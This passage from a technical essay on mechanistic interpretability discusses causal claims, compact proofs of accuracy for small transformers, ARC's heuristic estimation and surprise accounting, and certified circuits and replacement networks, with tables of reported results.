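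At the interventional level, the researcher sets the layer's activations to a chosen value r* and compares P(y | do(r = r*)) with the normal refusal rate. The "do" means that the researcher imposed this value rather than observing it. If refusals become more common, changing this layer changes refusal on the kinds of prompts tested. Other layers might have the same effect, so this isn't evidence that the layer is the only refusal mechanism. The effect might also differ on a new type of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals.

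The counterfactual level concerns a single case. For example, after a model complies with a harmful request in prompt x₀, a researcher might ask what change to its activations would have made it refuse. The answer applies only to that run. Extending it to other prompts requires a general account of how the relevant variables work.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data, which seems too pessimistic when the intervention is fully specified. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't rerun a patient's illness with a different drug. The hard part is specifying the intervention. For example, researchers can't answer "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" until they decide which activations count as recognising harm.

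The researcher also has to decide which other parts of the model to hold fixed during an intervention. Disabling GPT-2's Name Mover Heads barely lowers the logit difference, because backup heads compensate. The logit difference would presumably fall much further if the experimenter held the backup heads at their original outputs. The claim "the model would have failed without these heads" could therefore be false in the first experiment and true in the second.

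The researcher's goal determines how small the equivalence class needs to be. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require identifying only the right subspace for a concept, while editing one fact requires identifying the individual elements within that subspace. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. This estimate depends heavily on how they classified verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use without meaning anything causal.

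These levels don't distinguish an average effect from an effect on every input, since both are interventional. The range of inputs is a separate part of the claim, and it determines whether a statistical test is enough or the claim needs a proof.

### The parts that resist formal statement

In the claim "This attention head moves the name to the output", the head and the output are easy to define. The head is a component of the network, and the output is a set of logits.

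"The name" is harder to make precise, because the analyst has to decide which differences between activations count as differences in the name. In causal scrubbing, the analyst does this by choosing which inputs count as equivalent. In causal abstraction, the choice is φ, and in the axioms it is α and γ. Researchers can test whether a choice works on new inputs, but the test can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. For example, if the prompts never vary the name separately from its position, a head that carries the position would look the same as one that carries the name.

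"Moves" is harder still, because it implies that later parts of the network normally use what the head writes. A patch can change the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use, as the parasite features do. Sutter, Yao and colleagues define those features as combinations of causally independent directions, but they say that independence within a network is not straightforward to define. Instead of a definition, they offer conditions that should usually be enough to establish it.

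The claim that a head moves names also doesn't specify which inputs it covers. People who make it mean more than sentences built from 15 templates, but less than all possible text. Geiger and colleagues note that people often have only a vague idea of what a task includes. Choosing a list of prompts makes that idea more definite, but two reasonable researchers could choose different lists.

Finally, an interpretation is supposed to help people understand the model. Palumbo and colleagues leave this out of their axioms because what counts as understandable is subjective and varies between fields. A formal test can compare the error of a short list with that of a decision tree, but it can't determine how much extra error is worth accepting for an explanation people can follow.

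## Proving a claim and the problem of leftover error

Researchers who understand why a network gets the right answers should be able to prove that it does without running it on every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to test interpretations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers and scored each proof by how much computation it needed and how close the guaranteed accuracy came to the true accuracy.

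Their theorems have the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

Here t is a random input, l is the right answer, and f is 1 if the model M gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't, so b is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A program computes b from the model's weights, and a written argument shows that, for any weights, the program never returns more than the true accuracy. The argument is short and the same for every model, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They didn't count the time spent studying the model, so a compact proof is quick to check but may be very hard to find.

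The interpretation only guides the design of the program. If the interpretation is wrong, the theorem is still true, but b comes out low.

### The largest of four numbers

The models receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. Each has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP layer, and about 8,300 parameters. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random seeds, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check the proofs against the exact answer.

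The researchers interpreted one model in detail and then confirmed that the others work the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of which number comes last. Each step up multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 63 gets about 3.4 times as much as 62 and about 12 times as much as 61. The head then copies the numbers it attends to by raising their logits. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such small numbers.

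The rest of the model seems to do very little. Removing the influence of a number's position on attention left the average accuracy at 99.93%, if anything slightly higher than before. By the usual standards of circuit research, the explanation would count as complete.

### Shortening the proof

The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. It needs no interpretation and gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the input multiplies the count of cases by 64. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be more than 10¹⁸ cases.

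A shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and the other two are 10 and 30. If the model is right when the other two are both 10 and when they are both 30, it must also be right when they are 10 and 30, because mixing the two cases can't put a wrong answer further ahead than the worse case does. (The full argument also has to allow for the order of the numbers.) The program then only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. The work grows with the cube of the number of possible values, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. Gross told Filan in the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that this step requires only the insight that the model gets its answer by attending to a single token.

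A proof that runs in less than cubic time has to use more of the interpretation. Attention rises so steeply with a number's size that the exact values of the smaller numbers hardly matter if the largest is far enough ahead. The program therefore assumes the most harmful values for them. It can't do this when the next-largest number is too close to the largest, so it counts those inputs, about 6.9% of the total, as errors.

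Other versions save work by simplifying the model's matrices. For example, the table of attention scores, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head could attend to, is close to a rank-one matrix, meaning that a single pattern accounts for nearly all of it. The program can compute that pattern exactly and put a limit on the remainder. These are some of the 102 proof strategies, with accuracies averaged over the 151 models:

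| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, without an averaging trick | 0.349 | 2²¹ |
| Simplified attention scores | 0.675 | 2²² |
| Simplified direct path from last number to output | 0.633 | 2²¹ |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the error | 0.0000034 | 2²¹ |
| Attention scores bounded without multiplying the matrices | 0.316 | 2²¹ |

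The cubic proof requires far less work and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The guarantee falls quickly for proofs that require even less work. The lowest figure in the table corresponds to about 57 certified inputs out of 16.8 million.

The simplified versions don't save operations over the plain sub-cubic proof here. Parts of their work grow more slowly with the size of the model and its vocabulary, so they would use fewer operations only in larger models. The low guarantees here suggest that guarantees may be low in those models too.

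In the sub-cubic proof, the averaging trick alone raised the guaranteed accuracy from 35% to 70% without any new facts about the model. Suppose the output is the sum of two terms that share a variable, and one term ranges from −5 to 5 while the other is always its exact negative. The sum is always 0. If the program minimizes each term separately, it gets −5 twice and a lower bound of −10 for the sum. The averaging trick avoids this by moving the shared part into one term before taking the minimum. A low guarantee may therefore reflect a loose proof as much as a poor interpretation.

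Gross and colleagues found a connection between understanding and proof length. The brute-force proof left about a billion free parameters unexplained, the cubic proof left 16,000, and the shorter proofs left between 4,000 and 8,000. Guarantees also tended to be better for models that fitted the interpretation more closely. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the attention table's closeness to a single pattern explained 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

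### Setting the unexplained parts to their worst values

A proof requires worst-case ablation, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation, instead of the replacement values used in ordinary ablation or causal scrubbing. The program replaces each unexplained part of the model with the possible value that most reduces the model's accuracy. If the model still gives the right answer, it must also give the right answer with the parts' real values.

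Worst-case ablation is a much harder test to pass by luck than causal scrubbing. A false hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing if its errors happen to cancel, but under worst-case ablation every error moves the output towards the wrong answer. In the earlier example with two redundant nodes, A and B, the circuit with only A looks perfect when the experimenter sets B to 0. But if B can take any value, the worst value for an input of 0 is 1, which makes the output 1 instead of 0. To prove anything about that case, the researcher has to include a fact about B.

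A strong guarantee shows that the parts the proof relies on are enough to produce the right answers, as long as the other parts stay within their limits. The explanation may still not be unique, since a different one might support an equally good proof.

### Why leftover error compounds

Worst-case ablation is weak because it adds up errors that would normally cancel. Suppose a model has 100 leftover errors, each of size 0.01 and equally likely to be positive or negative. At worst, they all have the same sign and add up to 1.0. If they are independent, their sum is typically about √100 × 0.01, or 0.1. With 10,000 such errors, the worst case is 100 and the typical sum is about 1. The gap widens as the model grows, so a proof can become useless even if the real error stays small.

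Gross and colleagues give an example of this from the attention scores. The model computes the table of scores by multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix and studied the product of what was left. They needed to know how much this leftover product could favour one number over another, which is the largest difference between two entries in the same row. For comparison, the score rises by about 7, in the same units, from one number to the next.

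| Method, for one model | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and measure it | 1.85 |
| Multiply the matrices and double the largest entry | About 2.0 |
| Multiply them into two groups, then bound the final product | 5.67 |
| Bound every multiplication without carrying it out | 97.06 |

The leftover part is actually about as large as a quarter of a step between neighbouring numbers. The weakest bound allows it to be as large as nearly 14 steps, so a program that uses this bound can't rule out that the head prefers 40 to 53.

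Bounds that take little compute are loose because they have to allow for the matrices lining up in the worst way. A matrix stretches some directions more than others. The four leftover matrices can stretch a vector by factors of at most about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30. But their product stretches a vector by at most 7.6, because the direction that one matrix stretches most is not the one that the next stretches most. Gross and colleagues found no way to establish this without doing at least some of the multiplication.

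Multiplying the four matrices is easy in a model this small. When Filan asked why anyone would avoid it, Gross said it isn't that bad even in large models, as long as nothing comes between the matrices. But most networks have nonlinear steps between them, such as the activation functions in MLP layers. A program would then have to consider all the ways those steps could interact, which could take as much work as running the model on every input. The four matrices are a simple stand-in for that harder problem.

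### Whether the leftover part is noise

The leftover matrices look random, and Gross and colleagues tested whether they are. They replaced the entries 100 times with random numbers from the same distribution and measured the largest difference in each product. This difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The value for the real matrices is 1.85, about four standard deviations higher, so the leftover part has some structure.

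The errors are larger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest this comes from the training data. When the largest number is high, the gap between it and the second largest is usually wider, so a small error in the attention score matters less and training does less to remove it.

This structure makes the leftover part about 40% larger than random numbers would, which is tiny compared with the gap between 1.85 and 97. Most of the looseness in the proof therefore comes from allowing for structure that the leftover part could have had but doesn't. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation for why errors don't compound. If they are right, better interpretability tools won't remove the problem, and neither will better automated provers, which can find a short proof only if one exists.

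Gross told Filan about some possible ways around this. Researchers could fine-tune a network to suppress the leftover part, although they would then have a proof about a different network. Fine-tuning also can't remove activity that is irrelevant to one task but necessary for another. For that, Gross would like to rearrange the network so that a systematic pattern, rather than chance, keeps things from interfering with one another. For instance, random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, but confirming this for a given set means comparing every pair. If the vectors followed a known pattern, one calculation might cover them all.

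Filan proposed computing only a random sample of the product's entries. Gross liked the idea but hadn't worked out the details. A sample would give a good estimate of the typical entry, but it could easily miss the few largest entries, which matter for a worst-case bound.

### The dispute over group operations

Proofs can also help researchers choose between rival explanations. One dispute was about small networks trained on group operations. A group is a set of actions in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as some single action in the set. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form a group, for example. The network receives two actions and must output the one that has their combined effect.

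In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued that such networks represent each action as a matrix and multiply the matrices. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that the networks instead sort the actions into classes, called cosets, and use those to work out the answer. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points out that both papers had passed peer review and seemed credible, yet contradicted each other. A third paper, by Wilson Wu and colleagues, brought the two explanations into one framework. According to Lan and colleagues, it showed that both were partly right, but that differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare directly.

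Wu and colleagues used proof bounds as a common measure for comparing explanations. Each explanation implies a way to shorten the proof, and the proof assumes the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, so an explanation with a serious gap should give a poor guarantee. This is better than comparing faithfulness scores, which depend on the method used in each paper to ablate the rest of the network.

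The comparison isn't completely fair, because the guarantee can double when someone finds a better way to write the proof, as the averaging trick showed. A good guarantee is solid evidence for an explanation because it is a theorem, but a poor one counts against an explanation only if the researchers worked as hard on its proof as on the others.

### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that supported the work of Gross and colleagues, doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that proof is too strict a standard, because a proof has to rule out every possible interaction between parts of the network, including those unrelated to the behaviour.

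Proving that something lacks structure is hard in mathematics too. If we treat the decimal digits of π as random, we can sensibly estimate that one digit in ten is a 0, but proving this is much harder. The organisation wants to reason about networks in the same way. A heuristic explanation gives a best estimate by assuming that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. If someone later finds more structure, the estimate changes.

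Circuit research often relies on unstated assumptions. Suppose one neuron detects curves and feeds into a later neuron that also detects curves. To guarantee anything about the later neuron, a researcher would have to prove that no other neuron cancels the signal from the first. In practice, researchers assume no such neuron exists unless they find one.

The organisation tried the approach on the models that find the largest of four numbers. Its explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of assuming the worst. The resulting estimates were much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proved guarantees were.

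Without a proof, researchers need another way to judge an explanation. The Alignment Research Center proposes surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), so one coin landing heads is worth 1 bit. The score is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour, given the explanation

and lower is better. The first term counts the choices and coincidences that the explanation relies on.

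The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It outputs "true" on all 256 possible inputs.

| What the explanation has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
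| The AND and OR gates in the two halves are swapped | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss. An OR gate with random inputs gives "true" three times in four, so noticing the last gate reduces the surprise considerably. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates raises the chance only to 78%, which reduces the total surprise by barely more than the 15 bits needed to describe the pattern. But together with the last observation, it shows that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. "X or not X" is always true, so the outputs are no longer surprising.

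Noticing the OR gate more than halves the total, but it doesn't prove that any output is "true", so it would earn no credit under a measure based on proofs. Surprise accounting also measures an explanation's length and accuracy in the same unit, whereas Gross and colleagues had no fixed rate for trading operations against guaranteed accuracy. The best explanation in this example is a proof, but the method doesn't require one.

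### Competing with random sampling

In 2025, the organisation adopted a more concrete goal. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that, for any network, there should be an estimator G that predicts the average output from the network's structure at least as well as random sampling does in about the same time. In a first, simplified version, the estimator's error has to satisfy

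(G − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M(x)]

which is the squared error to expect from running the model M on 1/ε² random inputs. With the time for 10,000 runs, for example, the squared error could be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance. The estimator may use an explanation of the network, as long as the explanation isn't much longer than the list of the network's parameters.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could just include the average output. The full version closes it by requiring the average in a randomly chosen context, since there are too many contexts to list all the answers.

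The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", which the organisation does not define formally. Roughly, it may not assume that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose the only explanation available suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because the explanation gives no reason to connect the other inputs with those 100. Nearly all patching results fail this standard because they generalise from a sample of prompts.

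*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gave the first strong results, for networks of MLP layers with random weights. Its algorithm doesn't run the network. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the averages, variances and higher-order correlations of the activations layer by layer. For a network of width n and fixed depth, reaching an error of ε takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling.

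The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that in networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the algorithm sometimes matched sampling's accuracy using less than a hundredth of the operations. It often took longer in practice because nobody had optimised the code for the hardware. The algorithm did even better on rare events. Sampling is nearly useless for events much rarer than one in N, where N is the number of samples. With a similar amount of computation, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than one in N to within 30%.

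Random networks are the easy case because they haven't learned anything that could break the assumption of randomness. The algorithm tracks only the simplest correlations, but in a trained network some of the more complicated ones may matter a great deal. The Alignment Research Center hopes to give the algorithm advice about which correlations to track, and to update that advice at every step of training. In 2025 it reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

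### Whether an estimate is good enough

A heuristic estimate guarantees nothing and may be least accurate in the cases that matter most. The Alignment Research Center gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only if three conditions are all true. If each has a one in a million probability and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about 3 million. But if the three conditions always occur together, the real probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate that assumes independence.

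The models of Gross and colleagues provide a milder real example. Treating the leftover part of the attention scores as random would have given an estimate of 1.31 for the largest difference, when the true value was 1.85. This estimate was much closer than the bound of 97, but it was too low, which is the wrong direction for safety.

Supporters of heuristic explanations reply that such errors always have a reason, and that researchers can correct the estimate once they find it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) accepts that heuristic arguments are sometimes wrong, but holds that whenever one fails, a better argument explains the failure. Even if this is true, researchers still have to judge when they have searched long enough. A proof doesn't require this judgement, because the worst case already includes any structure they have missed.

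Training makes the search harder because gradient descent selects a network's weights for the behavior they produce, whereas the digits of π weren't selected for anything. The same overview notes that, in the worst case, someone could scramble a network so thoroughly that studying its weights would reveal nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. It therefore argues that researchers will have to watch training and record structure as it forms, which they can't do once a model has been trained.

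The theory for random networks includes a guarantee, but only about the average error over all random choices of weights, so the theory could still be badly wrong for a particular network. The guarantee is similar to the statistical claims in earlier sections, except that the sample consists of networks instead of prompts.

A guarantee can be too weak to use. A proof that a model is at least 32% accurate is correct, but if the true accuracy is 99.9%, an estimate near that figure is more useful for deciding whether to rely on the model. Testing a few thousand random inputs is a better way still to measure average accuracy. Proofs and heuristic estimates are worth the effort mainly for rare failures, because random testing then takes too many inputs. Three million random inputs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, but the same confidence in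 a rate below one in a trillion would take three trillion inputs.

Gross suggested to Filan that researchers could also combine the two approaches, proving what they can about the structured parts of a network and using heuristic or sampling-based estimates for the rest. They would then know which parts of the conclusion rested on an assumption of randomness, though they wouldn't have a guarantee.

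### How far this goes beyond toy models

The models Gross and colleagues studied lack the MLP and normalisation layers that ordinary language models have, and the researchers left both to future work. They also couldn't shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying. GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, has about 15,000 times as many parameters as these models.

Heuristic methods have worked on larger networks, but mostly on ones with random weights. An earlier project on estimating the probability of rare outputs found that methods using the model's internals did better than simple sampling. According to a summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, the team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for such networks.

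Even very small trained networks remain difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. The organisation would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to match random sampling with a mechanistic estimate for most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters. Its 2026 overview says that the researchers don't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of using structure to produce a better estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

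In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes how far this work is from explaining current language models. The only way to find out how often GPT-5.6 solves random maths problems of a simple kind is to run it and count. Christiano is confident that an explanation exists in principle, but thinks there is a less than even chance that finding such explanations is practical. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

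## Guarantees for narrower claims

Compact proofs bound a model's accuracy over every possible input, but so far they have worked only for tiny models. Three papers prove narrower statements. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that a few edits to a dataset won't change which components are chosen for a circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) guarantees that a circuit's output stays close to the full model's when the input changes slightly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds how much a replacement network can differ from the layer it replaces.

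| | Fixed | Free to vary | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anani and colleagues | Model, discovery method and settings | Up to r examples in the dataset | Each certified component keeps majority support, with 99.9% confidence |
| Hadad and colleagues | Model, circuit and three images | Every pixel, by up to ε | The circuit's score for the right class stays within δ of the model's |
| Ladner and Althoff | Model, replacement network, one layer and one sentence | The activations at that layer, within a box | No coordinate of the replacement's output is off by more than δ |

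### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

Rerunning a circuit search on resampled data often changes the result, and Anani and colleagues use this variation to decide which components to keep. Their method works with any discovery algorithm. In each run, it deletes each example with probability p and searches for a circuit using the rest. After 1,000 runs, it certifies a component as part of the circuit if more than a share τ of the runs, such as 95%, included it, and as outside the circuit if more than that share left it out. It abstains on the remaining components and excludes them from the final circuit.

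The guarantee covers up to r changes, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The formula holds because replacing one photograph affects only the runs that keep it. With p = 0.6, 60% of runs delete the photograph and give the same circuit as before, so a component's share can fall by at most 40 percentage points. A component that appeared in 95% of runs still appears in at least 55%, which is a majority. With two replacements, only 36% of runs are sure to be unaffected and the share could fall to 31%, so the guarantee covers only one change.

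The same argument shows that the guarantee is weaker than Anani and colleagues' claim that the certified circuit remains unchanged. Their proof establishes only that each certified component keeps its majority. A component that drops from 95% to 55% would no longer reach the threshold, so rerunning the method on the changed dataset could leave it out. Rerunning could also add a component that had narrowly missed the threshold.

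Tests of the method used ResNet-101, an image classifier, with 50 photographs per class, and GPT-2 small, with 100 prompts per task. The sizes below are the share of components kept.

| Model and task | Changes covered | Ordinary circuit: size | Certified circuit: size | Ordinary circuit: accuracy | Certified circuit: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 1 | 70% | 34% | 83% | 95% |
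| GPT-2, indirect object | 9 | 30% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2, harder version | 42 | 20% | 12.5% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 50 | 4% | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Certified circuits were also more accurate than circuits chosen by a simple majority of the same runs, so the strict threshold improves accuracy beyond what averaging achieves. When the researchers repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds, the image circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.97. The procedure took only about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search, because it computed the scores for each image once and reused them. On a vision transformer, though, certified and ordinary circuits differed in peak accuracy by at most about two points.

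The image accuracies need careful interpretation because each class's circuit is tested only on images of that class. A circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard classifiers often get wrong, the full model got 7% right and the certified circuits got 94%. A circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour would also reproduce its mistakes, so part of this improvement probably comes from a bias towards the circuit's own class.

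The largest guarantees for GPT-2 have a different problem. They use p = 0.99, so each run keeps one prompt out of 100 on average, and about 37% of runs keep none. An edge therefore can't appear in more than 85% of runs unless the search also returns it without any data. This makes the guarantee depend on how the procedure treats empty runs. If it redraws them, changed prompts appear in a larger share of runs than the formula assumes, and the guarantee covers fewer changes. The guarantee for nine changes on the indirect-object task doesn't have this problem, because it uses p = 0.95 and fewer than 1% of runs are empty.

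### Circuits that stay close to the model

Hadad and colleagues keep the dataset fixed and vary the input. Let f_G(z) be the full network's output on image z, and f_C(z) the circuit's output with everything outside it set to zero. They require

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z within ε of x

where "within ε" means that no pixel differs from the original image x by more than ε. There are infinitely many such images, so testing examples can't establish the claim. A neural-network verifier can, because it computes limits on the output over the whole region at once, and splits the region into smaller pieces when the limits are too loose. Verifiers normally check one network, so the researchers joined the model and the circuit into a single network with a shared input and had the verifier limit the difference.

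The search also uses the verifier. The algorithm starts with the full network and tries to remove one component at a time, working back from the last layers. It removes a component only if the verifier confirms that the remaining components still meet the requirement around three images of the same class. The ordinary search used for comparison follows the same steps but checks only the three images themselves.

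| Images | Components | Ordinary circuit: size | Certified circuit: size | Ordinary circuits that meet the guarantee | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | About 30 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
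| Runways (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

An ordinary search took less than half a second on average. It checked no altered images, so its high failure rate is unsurprising. A search that checked a few hundred would be a fairer comparison and would still take little compute.

A wider guarantee needs a larger circuit. When the researchers raised ε from 0.01 to 0.05 for the digits, the average certified circuit grew from 16 neurons to 29, nearly the whole network. On the runway images, doubling ε to 0.01 left an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters in the circuit.

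The certificate also depends on what counts as a match. For digits, δ was 2 logits, enough to cut the odds of the right class about sevenfold. The requirement also covered only the right class's score, so a circuit could meet it and still choose another class. When the researchers instead required the right class to keep half its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the ordinary circuits passed.

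A second guarantee covers the choice of replacement values. The image stays fixed, while the components outside the circuit can take any values they could have on nearby images. For digits, the certified circuits had 17 neurons, compared with 20 in ordinary ones. For CIFAR-10, with a much stricter tolerance, the certified circuits kept 66 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes each. Verification is the bottleneck in both cases. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to reach larger models as verifiers improve, but exact verification is NP-hard, so its running time can grow extremely fast with network size.

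### Replacement networks under paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff verify one layer at a time, which lets them work with language models. For an SAE, they look for the smallest δ they can prove in

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every activation h in a box

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest error in any coordinate. For a transcoder, the difference is between its output and that of the MLP layer it replaces.

To build the box, they take a sentence, choose a word with several meanings, and paraphrase the text before it. They run the model on every version and record the activation at the chosen word. The box extends from the lowest to the highest recorded value in each coordinate. A verifier then proves an upper limit on the error inside the box, and an optimisation attack searches for the largest error. The true worst case lies between the largest error found and the proven limit. For GPT-2, both values rise in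 later layers, so the trend isn't only due to a loose upper limit.

They also measured how many of the 20 most active features the attack could displace. Minor paraphrases replace one word with a synonym, while major ones are full rewrites by a language model. The table gives the Jaccard index between the top 20 features before and after the attack.

| Model | Replacement | Minor: layer average | Minor: worst layer | Major: layer average | Major: worst layer |
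|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
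| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The drops of 73% and 95% that the paper highlights are the worst-layer results for GPT-2's SAE, which is by far the least stable in the table. An index of 0.27 means that eight or nine of the 20 features remain, and 0.05 means that about two do.

These figures probably overstate how many features a sentence loses when it is reworded. The attack can choose any point in the box, and a box with hundreds of dimensions contains many points that no paraphrase produces.

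Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 SAE with a loss that penalises the possible error over the whole box. The proved limit on this error fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features on the original sentences fell from 74 to 14. But the median limit was still about 50, although a typical box extends at most 0.69 from the original activation in any coordinate. With a much smaller box, extending only 0.01, retraining raised the median limit from 11 to 30. The retrained SAE presumably reconstructs the original sentences less accurately.

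Even after retraining, only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to stay there. The verifier proves that a feature stays by calculating its lowest possible score in the box and checking that fewer than 20 other features could reach that score. This test is cautious because it assumes that all the other features can have their highest scores at once, which may be impossible for a single activation. The true number of features that always stay could be higher. The top 20 is also an odd measure for this SAE, which has 14 active features on average, because it usually includes some inactive ones.

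### Whether a changed feature is an error

A replacement network should show different features if the model itself computes something different. Ladner and Althoff found that the model changed its predicted next token on 21% of the minor paraphrases. They conclude that the model is fragile and that this fragility, rather than the retrained SAE, explains the loss of features.

The 21% figure is a good reason not to count every changed feature as a mistake, but it doesn't show where the changes come from. It is based on actual paraphrases, while the feature results come from the worst points in a box. The prediction also stayed the same for the other 79%. The predicted token is a crude measure of what the model is doing. It can change because two words were almost equally probable, or stay the same while a lot changes inside the model.

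A better test would check whether features change when the model's activations hardly move. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) reports that small changes to a prompt could alter SAE features "without notably affecting the base LLM's activations". At least some of the instability therefore comes from the SAE. An SAE can amplify a small change because it sets weak features to zero, so a feature just above the cut-off can disappear and another can take its place.

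### From one layer to the whole model

A proof about the whole model would start with every allowed paraphrase and follow the set of possible activations through each attention and MLP layer. Current verifiers have to overestimate this set at each step, and for a language model it soon becomes too large to be useful. Ladner and Althoff instead built a separate box at each layer from the paraphrases they had run. Another allowed combination of synonyms could produce an activation outside the box, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

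Ladner and Althoff propose joining the layers by calculating every output that a block of the model could produce from its box, then checking that they all fit inside the next block's box. If every block passed, the separate guarantees would together cover the whole model. The boxes are currently too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2, and enlarging them makes the limits much worse. In a test with boxes of equal width in every coordinate, extending the box from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the median limit for retrained SAEs from 95 to about 18,000. They also suggest giving the verifier more time or retraining parts of the language model to make it more robust.

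Guarantees about average behaviour are easier to obtain. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced one layer's activations with their SAE reconstructions and proved a statistical limit of this form:

model's average loss ≤ loss measured through the SAE + average change in loss caused by the SAE + allowance for features missing from the calibration data + sampling error

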